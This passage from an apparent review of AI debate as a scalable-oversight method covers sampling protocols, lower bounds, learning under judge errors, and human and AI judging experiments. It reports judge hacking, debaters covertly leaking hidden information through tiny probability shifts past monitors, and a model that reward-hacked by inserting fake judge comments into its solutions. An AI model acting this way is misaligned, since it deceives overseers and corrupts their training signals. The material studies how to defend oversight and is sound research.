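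In the proof, Bob starts with uniform probabilities and adjusts them whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can tell them from the true answers. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left, so Alice can't benefit from his remaining errors. Nobody could actually run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and finding him is left to training.

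Because Bob's numbers are fitted to a particular Alice, the result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whenever Alice leads and both play nearly optimally in this sense, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The proof has a strict condition that stable splits, and Alice's knowledge of the sub-claims, may each be missing for at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For a guarantee of 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and three rounds, that limit is about one question in 25,600.

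### Bob samples instead

Li and colleagues have since presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, an AI research agent named Alice has used a statistical assumption in a social science paper. She says the assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Bob wants to check her claim without reading them all.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her. If there is no majority, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers, the difference between two thirds and one half. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are suspect. If he picks one of her supposed supporters at random, his chance of picking a misreported paper is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false report could have produced the majority, and his chance could have been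 as low as 1/50.

The general protocol repeats these steps at each level.

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply what she has claimed, or she loses at once.
2. Bob measures how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob selects one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

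After d levels, a human judge checks the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many parts of an input a program must read. A block is any set of sub-claims. It is sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all the sub-claims in it would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity is then the largest possible total weight:

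maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

subject to: for every sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem, in which the goal is to put as much total weight on the blocks as the limits on single elements allow. This maximum total weight is also the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable. If someone picks each block B with probability ε times its weight w_B and changes the answers in the chosen block, each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, but the conclusion changes with probability ε times the total weight.

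Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of zero or more on each sub-claim:

minimise Σ t_i over all sub-claims i,

subject to: for every sensitive block B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

Bob solves the dual and selects sub-claim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the total weight, which is at most ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all the sub-claims she answered wrongly would change it. Those sub-claims therefore form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1, and Bob selects one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

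If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers are in support, she needs at least 17 false reports to turn a minority into a majority. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. (The figure of 4 is for exactly two thirds against exactly one half.) If Alice claims only 50 supporters, each is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50.

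The chances multiply from level to level, so a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64. The chance that N runs all miss is at most (63/64)^N, which falls below 1% at N = 293. Each run ends with one question to the human judge, so 293 runs take 293 questions. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299 questions.

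| What Alice claims at each of three levels | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers support her | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 papers support her | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims hold, and all are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last case, random sampling takes more questions than checking everything. If the limit ρ is 4, Bob would reject both fragile arguments at the first level.

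### A strategy that is best against any opponent

Alice wins every run if she is honest and has a suitable split, whatever Bob does. Bob's sampling has the same guaranteed chance of catching a false claim whatever strategy Alice uses, and developers can make that chance as high as they want with enough repetition. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is best whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best probabilities depend on Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies make training more stable and tractable. Their guarantee also applies to each question separately, so Alice can't make up for a lie on one question with honest answers on others.

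Bob also needs less knowledge than before. Geoffrey Irving says that the 2025 protocol summarised in Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires the two debaters to have similar knowledge and computing power. A much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, and the human judge settles whether the last sub-claim is true. Bob's calculation can still be large, because the dual has one constraint for every sensitive block and there may be up to 2^q − 1 blocks. For a majority vote, however, symmetry gives the answer directly.

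### No protocol can do much better by asking questions alone

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which limits what any cleverer protocol could achieve. They give the checking side every advantage. An honest Bob and the judge work as one. They see the whole tree of sub-claims and can question Alice as much as they like, and they may choose each question to the human-judgment oracle in the light of earlier answers. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two claims at the bottom of the tree lead to the same question. Then a checker who may be wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

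(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions.

For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error rate, the minimum is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times the minimum. If ρ and d increase while the error rate stays fixed, the two numbers grow in the same way.

The proof uses two possible sets of human answers that differ only on one group of bottom-level claims, chosen so that the main conclusion is true under one set of answers and false under the other. High sensitivity guarantees that some such group exists that the checker seldom asks about. With m questions, the chance of asking about at least one claim in the group is at most m/ρ^d. If the checker asks about none of them, it cannot tell the two cases apart.

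The paper calls this a black-box lower bound, and the black box is human judgment. A protocol can ask a person questions but has no access to the process that produces the answers. In discussions of alignment, "black box" usually refers to the AI model, but this theorem does not limit what researchers could learn from a model's weights.

The bound still holds for doubly-efficient debate. The judge asks at most one question when human answers are consistent, but the bound also counts the times Bob consults the oracle. In the 99-way tree, the judge would ask one question, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims at the bottom.

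Further progress therefore means dropping one of the assumptions. Shamir's method avoids limits of this kind. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt it to human judgment, but they leave room for some weaker relaxation. The bound also allows Alice any strategy, whereas a real system has limited computing power. Perhaps Bob, who can solve the same problems as Alice, could exploit that limit.

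### Which real questions have robust arguments?

The researchers who designed both protocols consider the stability condition reasonable in itself. They say that when each step of an argument depends on fuzzy human judgment, people should be very suspicious of a conclusion that needs every step to be right. Suppose a conclusion has a one-vote majority of 50 papers, and a reader is 95% sure of each of them. Two or three of those papers are probably wrong, and one would be enough to overturn the result. A careful reader would reject such an argument, so it is reasonable for a debate to reject it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and in law, where a conclusion usually rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

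Proofs are different, because one false step invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters supply machine-checkable proofs, written in Lean, for mathematical sub-claims and debate only the fuzzier ones. That would help wherever someone can state the claim formally. For computer code, they propose that Alice back up her program with many tests, so that Bob's doubts about any one of them matter little. Tests can support the claim that a program usually does what it should, but they give much less support to the claim that it has no flaw an attacker could use, because that depends on every part of the code being sound. Many of the assurances people would want about a powerful AI system's work are of this second kind.

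Beth Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol's stability requirement excludes arguments in which errors can build up, such as long proofs, and she thought the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always defeat obfuscation by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano had wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. Ideally, she would like a protocol that detects when the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw, and accepts large, fragile arguments in those cases.

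She also allows that such arguments may be less necessary than the physics debates suggested. The honest debaters in those experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered the same remedy in 2025, before the definition of stability was corrected. They argued that enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument, through a majority-voting method that goes back to von Neumann. But they doubted that a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell whether the pieces were independent.

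Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how many real questions have stable arguments, which is an empirical matter. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggests one way to start measuring this. The debaters would read a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics would not settle the dispute. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau is unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

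## Does training produce honest debaters, and what if the judge errs?

The theorems on debate show that honest play is an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater gains by departing from it alone. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, it is also a dominant strategy. But developers don't choose a debater's strategy directly. They start with a model that plays badly, reward it for winning and hope that it ends up playing honestly. We need a separate argument that training will find the equilibrium, because a perfect strategy can exist without anyone finding it, as in chess. The theorems also assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. If the judge errs, debaters may learn perfect play that leads to the wrong verdict.

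### Learning a game with too many moves

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study how two debaters could reach an equilibrium by playing the same game many times. They measure progress by regret, the reward a player would have earned by always making the single best move in hindsight, minus the reward it did earn. If both players' average regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play over time approaches an equilibrium.

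The difficulty is the number of possible moves, N. If an argument is 1,000 bits long, N is 2^1000, and the usual learning methods take time that grows with N. Chen and colleagues instead give each player an oracle, standing in for a capable AI model, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. A perfect oracle of this kind isn't enough, because an efficient learner may still have a regret of about √N, which here is 2^500, or roughly 10^150. The learner does far better if the oracle adds random noise to the score of every move before picking the highest. After T rounds, its regret is then at most of the order of

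√(T × ln N).

For N = 2^1000, ln N is about 693, so the average regret after T rounds is about √(693/T), ignoring constants, and falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds. In small experiments with language models, Chen and colleagues found that adding noise improved debate outcomes in some scenarios.

Lechner and colleagues report that Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan obtained efficient strategies for a similar setting in *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025). In both papers, the same pair of arguments always earns the same payoff, and the debaters can search those payoffs through the oracle. Both also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. Chen and colleagues take this assumption from the 2018 debate paper, where it rests on the premise that lies are harder to tell convincingly than to refute. If a judge consistently preferred a well-told lie, the same algorithm would converge on telling it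 equally quickly.

### Learning what convinces the judge

Lechner and colleagues drop the assumption that debaters can look up what wins. In each round of their model, Alice answers a yes-or-no question and argues for her answer, Bob argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a list of ways the judge might work but not which one is real. Under every judge on the list, perfect play would lead to the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if Alice's answer is wrong.

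The debaters receive only the judge's verdicts, not the true answer. Even a faultless judge can give a misleading verdict, because the verdict depends on what both sides say, and Bob may miss the reply that would have refuted Alice.

This makes it risky to reward debaters only for winning. Suppose the same question comes up every round and Alice has two arguments to choose from. If she uses the decisive one, the judge rules for the true answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge rules for whichever answer Bob names. Alice doesn't know which argument is decisive, so she keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses. Bob wants to limit his worst-case losses, but in the worst case Alice starts with the true answer and the decisive argument, and he loses every round whatever he does. By that standard all his strategies are equally good, including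 agreeing with everything Alice proposes.

If Bob agrees with everything, Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with the false answer and the weak argument. She then wins every round and never changes either one, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

Lechner and colleagues therefore measure Bob by his regret, which here excludes the rounds that no reply could have won. If Bob minimises this regret, he objects every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. They also prove that, in general, the number of mistakes never exceeds Alice's regret plus Bob's. This is because Alice can't be wrong in a round that Bob had no way of winning, and in every other round one of them loses a point that better play would have saved. Developers would have trouble using this measure directly, since they would need to know which of Alice's arguments Bob could have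 refuted.

### Opponents and partners

Minimising regret doesn't always work either. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with one special question, which the judge answers correctly whatever the debaters say, and unlimited ordinary questions. The answer to every ordinary question is no, but Alice can defend it only by guessing which of two arguments the judge will accept, and the accepted argument may change each time. If Bob always objects, he will beat her on half of these questions, however well she plays. Her worst-case regret is therefore T/2, and any strategy that does no worse than that counts as optimal.

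One such strategy is to answer the special question at random every time. If that question comes up every round, Alice is wrong half the time, even though the judge announces the right answer each time. Two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake, because they would always answer no to ordinary questions and would learn the answer to the special one from the judge's first verdict on it.

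Lechner and colleagues say that opposed debaters cannot learn in such cases, but their proof shows only that they can fail to learn. An Alice who remembered the verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. This is still a problem for a training method, because an objective that scores the two Alices equally gives no reason to expect training to produce the better one.

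The cooperating debaters have a large built-in advantage because both want to find the truth. Lechner and colleagues treat the pair as a single learner, so their result measures how much a learner could learn from the verdicts. It does not show how to make two AI systems want the truth, which is most of what debate was supposed to achieve. Lechner and colleagues suggest training cooperating agents as a promising and little-explored direction.

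### How many mistakes a learner must make

Lechner and colleagues measure exactly how hard a learning problem is for cooperating debaters. In their setup, a hostile examiner chooses the questions and verdicts as the debates go on. The examiner doesn't have to decide in advance which judge is the real one, but at least one judge on the list must always fit every verdict given so far. The debate learning dimension, d, is the largest number of mistakes the examiner can force on the best learner that doesn't use randomness. If d is infinite, no such learner has a guaranteed limit on its number of mistakes.

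Ordinary online learning, in which a learner predicts an answer and then sees the correct one, has a similar measure called the Littlestone dimension. The debate version is more complicated because the learner never finds out whether it was right. It has to keep a separate count of its past mistakes for every judge that is still possible.

One of the paper's examples has a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge never says yes, or the answer is yes but the judge says so only on hearing one particular argument, and the debaters don't know which one. For d = 5 there are 20 arguments. Alice and Bob can try two per round, so they need ten rounds to try them all. If Alice alternates between yes and no during those rounds, she makes five mistakes and then knows the answer.

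### The cost of wrong verdicts

Now suppose the judge may wrongly say no in up to 20 rounds. The judge can then reject the winning argument 20 times before accepting it, so the debaters have to try each argument 21 times before they can rule it out. This takes 210 rounds, and if Alice keeps alternating, she makes 105 mistakes instead of five.

Lechner and colleagues prove that no clever strategy avoids this kind of growth. For every d there are learning problems in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes of the order of

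d × k.

In ordinary online learning, k wrong answers cost at most about

k + √(k × L) + L

mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension. With d = L = 5 and k = 20, the first expression gives 100 and the second gives 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. With k = 2,000, they give 10,000 and 2,105. Both expressions leave out constants, so these figures show how the costs grow and don't predict actual numbers of mistakes. (The paper's guarantee that a learner can always do about this well has a constant of 16, which makes 1,600 mistakes for d = 5 and k = 20.) In the long run, an ordinary learner's error rate comes down to the rate of wrong answers it receives. A debate learner's error rate can stay several times higher than the judge's.

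A second example shows how this happens. The true answer is the same for every question. Each debater has two arguments, and of the four combinations, three lead the judge to the true answer and one to the false answer. With a reliable judge, the debaters can argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts, and they will make fewer than nine mistakes on average however long they continue. But if the judge rules for the false answer in a third of the rounds regardless of the arguments, the true answer wins only half the time (3/4 × 2/3). The verdicts are then no more informative than coin flips, and Alice is wrong half the time. A learner who saw the answers directly, with a third of them wrong, would soon notice which answer was more common.

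A wrong verdict a third of the time is a high error rate, and Lechner and colleagues designed these problems to be hard. In both examples, the errors also all point the same way, away from the truth. Errors split evenly between the two sides would do less damage because they would partly cancel out. Real judges' errors may not split evenly either. In 14 of 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of AI judges' errors were endorsements of a wrong answer.

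### Judge hacking

A debater that learns which mistakes a judge tends to make can steer debates towards them. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses this problem. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the analysis shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

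In the disputed sum from earlier, Alice lost because the judge could add 17 and 8. If the judge reliably got that one addition wrong, Bob would trace the error to the right place, object correctly and still lose. Alice chooses where to put the error, so she could win even if the judge added every other pair of numbers correctly. Her success therefore depends on whether she can make the debate end on any claim that the judge gets wrong, and the judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

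Asking more people the same question doesn't remove this kind of error. In the doubly-efficient protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues average many human answers and assume the average is correct. If most people share a misconception, the average will reflect it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites research in which even trained judges were prone to hindsight bias, statistical mistakes and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears.

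Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could reduce the risk if their members are diverse. As a rough calculation, suppose each juror reliably misjudges 1% of all claims, and Alice can steer the debate to any of the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the 99-way tree described earlier. A single juror gets about 9,700 of them wrong. If three jurors with unrelated errors vote, the majority is wrong only on the roughly 290 claims that at least two of them misjudge. With seven jurors, the expected number of wrong majority votes is below one.

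The calculation assumes that the jurors' blind spots are unrelated. If all seven jurors share a misconception, they will misjudge the same 9,700 claims as a single juror. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues predict this failure for juries with shared biases. People who grew up with the same textbooks, or copies of one language model, may well share many blind spots. Even the 290 claims that three independent jurors would still misjudge could be enough for a debater that searches well. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater can find, not only on typical ones. They leave open how much weight to give a juror's confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

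Debate may still be harder to exploit than training a single model on a judge's rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained on an AI judge's rewards for mathematics tasks learned to convince the judge instead of solving the problems, and that training two debaters against each other reduced this.

### Hidden aims in honest debates

A debate can be misused even if the judge is perfect and both debaters are truthful. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. It also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody has asked about the cause. Many true facts would establish the danger, and the debater picks those that point towards poor maintenance. Every statement is accurate, and the verdict is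 still correct.

Holland and colleagues call this task-admissible latent optimisation. They give the debater a task score Φ, which here is its chance of winning, and a latent score Ψ, which measures progress towards its other aim. A strategy is admissible if its expected task score is at least some threshold γ. Among the admissible strategies, the debater chooses the one with the highest expected value of

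Φ + λΨ,

where λ says how much it cares about the other aim. If only one strategy could win, the debater would have no choice to exploit. The trouble comes from tasks that many strategies can win.

Holland and colleagues measure the effect in the doubly-efficient protocol, where Bob can't object to very small errors in Alice's probabilities. Suppose Alice knows whether a hidden fact is true. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if it is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is now the protocol's precision parameter, an honest Bob almost never stops the debate. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation would end in yes.

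For the least fragile plans, d is 150 and the limit on Δ is 1/2,400. On a step where the true probability is 75%, Alice would say 75.04% or 74.96%. No single step reveals anything noticeable, but the shifts all point the same way and slightly change how often the answer to a step is yes. Holland and colleagues prove that the information about the hidden fact in the judge's view of the debate is at least of the order of

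h × min(1, Δ² × T),

where T is the number of rounds and h is how uncertain the fact was beforehand, in bits. Disclosure therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds until there is nothing left to disclose. Doubling the shift quadruples it.

Information leaks slowly this way. With Δ near 1/2,400, Δ² × T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, which together convey a single yes or no. The formula measures what someone could work out from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it or changes any belief. A debater that chose its evidence in ordinary language, as in the bridge example, might convey far more in a few sentences, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

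### Checking for drift

Holland and colleagues considered rewarding Alice for staying close to the human answers. They rejected this as a general solution because a debater with a strong enough competing aim would accept the lower reward. Instead, they let Bob make a second kind of objection, that Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W rounds. The judge then compares her probabilities with human answers for all of those rounds and averages the differences, keeping their signs so that chance errors mostly cancel and a constant shift remains.

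Alice loses the challenge if the absolute value of the average is at least 1/(4d√W). An honest Alice still wins a debate about a true claim with probability at least 3/5. If Alice shifts every probability by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150.

The window has to be fairly long to be useful. Bob previously couldn't catch shifts below 1/(16d), and 1/(d√W) falls to that level only at W = 256. If the judge sampled each of those 256 rounds as heavily as a single disputed step, one drift challenge would take about 5 billion answers for d = 150, while the debaters' work per round would stay the same.

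The check also looks only for average drift. Alice could raise her probabilities in odd rounds and lower them in even rounds if the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. Her average drift would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could infer the hidden fact from the transcript as easily as before. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied. The check can't detect a debater that states exact probabilities and chooses which true evidence to present.

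## What have experiments with debate shown?

In the theorems, skilled debaters narrow a claim step by step until the judge has only one small question to settle. In most experiments, two people or AI models instead exchange a few short statements, and the judge then decides the whole question. These experiments can show whether debate helps real judges, but they don't test the theorems' guarantees.

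### Early trials and the hidden story

Irving and colleagues included a small experiment in their 2018 paper. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% without debate to 88.9% with it. The debaters chose their pixels by searching ahead, so their play came fairly close to the strong play the theory assumes. But every revealed pixel was genuine, so a debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

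Later researchers tested debate on reading comprehension. Julian Michael describes the usual design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters, but not the judge, have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Each debater argues for a different answer to a question about the story and can support it with verified quotations. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

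Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate such stories for one or two turns and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let people debate at greater length, and judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Debate raised accuracy to 76% for AI judges and 88% for human judges, from 48% and 60% respectively when they had neither the story nor a debate.

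Kenton and colleagues (2024) then included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

The results therefore depend largely on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. When the judge can't see the story, an honest debater can win by quoting the decisive line. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The theorems are mainly about a judge who has the whole problem but lacks the time or ability to work through it. Trials that hide the story from the judge give only indirect evidence about that kind of judge.

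### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people recruited online, in a study accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For example, a participant who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would tend to get the more specific questions about them wrong too. About half the participants in each part of the study started with a false belief of this kind.

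Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The researchers told each copy which statement to defend and gave it three turns of up to 100 words.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, a gain at least this large would appear about 2.8% of the time (p = .028, after correction for multiple comparisons). In the consultancy group, where participants questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

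The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With so few participants, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it can't be distinguished from guessing between two statements. The evidence for debate is the group's improvement, but part of that may be luck, because the debate group began about ten points below the consultancy group on the same kind of question. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that reading a debate improved people's answers, but weaker evidence that debate is better than a single adviser.

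A single adviser can help in other conditions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working without help. But that assistant had no instructions to defend a false answer, whereas the consultant did in half of Carro and colleagues' sessions.

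Carro and colleagues also checked whether the benefit carried over to a related question. A separate group read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. This group got 58.4% right, almost the same as the main debate group but not significantly better than chance.

Confident participants were right more often. Of all those who had read a debate on the question they were answering, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers might therefore use only confident verdicts as a training signal, although a cut-off of 85 would leave little more than a quarter of all verdicts.

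Combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. When the researchers sorted participants into 72 small groups and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, 33 groups (45.8%) reached the correct verdict before the debate and 47 (65.3%) did after it (p = .028). The researchers formed these groups from answers they had already collected, so the result is not independent confirmation that debate works. Live discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

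The study tests a basic premise of debate, that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one, with real people who may already believe the lie. It doesn't test what happens after debaters have seen thousands of verdicts and learned which mistakes people make. The questions also required only short reasoning and were hard because few people know the facts. No outside experts had checked the statements.

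### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. These are the scores of six judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
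| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No (p = .068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, which left debate little to add. With debate, the small open model Gemma went from mostly right to no better than guessing, so a judge that can't assess the arguments may be better off without them. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Their human judges don't easily fit this pattern, since they were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still benefited.

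The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief got 13% of questions right before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20%. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the experiment may partly have measured how a model handles conflicting instructions.

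Experiments with panels of AI judges gave some support to the worry that judges with the same blind spots will repeat one another's errors. Panels containing only copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate with seven members than with three. In three-member panels, outvoted judges gave in about 26% of the time when they were right but only 18% of the time when they were wrong. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help seven-member panels drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members of these panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the gain might not come from mixing the models.

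In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict which AI judges would benefit from debate. A strong model wrote a solution to a coding, logic or mathematics problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model from the same family judged the solution. In five of eight combinations of models and subject, judges were 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate with a critic than when the first model defended its own answer without one. The other three combinations showed no clear change.

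The researchers' main measure was macro-F1 rather than plain accuracy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, while plain accuracy can overrate a judge who accepts every solution. If a model is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge is also right 60.8% of the time but scores only 0.378 out of 1 on macro-F1.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an earlier paper by Elasky and colleagues, tested five pairings of models and found that debate helped in three. Those three differed from the other two in two ways. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points for itself, whereas the judges in the other two tended to summarise what the critic had said. In one pairing where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without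 a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The paper can't establish which difference matters, because it covered only five pairings and the two differences always appeared together.

Even in a successful pairing, the judge may rely on the critic more than it should. The stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges uncritically accepting what a better-informed critic says, though they note that critics also tend to be wrong on the harder questions. A single critique was about as useful as a full exchange of rebuttals.

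A reader objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. The researchers accept that their critic is not adversarial. They tested whether a weak judge can use a stronger model's objections, but not whether those objections stay useful when the critic is rewarded for winning.

### Training debaters

The 2018 proposal was to use debate for training, so debates between ready-made models test only part of it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, presents the first debate training to improve judges' accuracy, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. The model trained by debating itself on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. It had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so training could make it better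 at arguing but not at choosing the right answer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind removed this restriction in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Their model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, practised on hard competition-style mathematics problems. In the debate condition, it wrote a solution as Alice and a short criticism of it as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers compared this with training on AI feedback, which used the same judge but no Bob. They used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train one further model for comparison.

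Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She had begun to write fake comments from the judge or from Bob into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

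At its best, the debate model solved 74.7% of held-out problems and the model trained without Bob solved 72.6%. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and the researchers attach more importance to accuracy staying near its peak. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when a model starts to get worse, so they don't know when to stop training. The researchers compared four training runs with debate to three without. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

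### Critics who exploit the judge

The DeepMind result depended on keeping Bob's criticisms short. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

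Bob's instructions had little effect in the end. The usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because he could gain reward only by turning the judge against Alice. Training for reward also taught Alice to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned a harmful aim in earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

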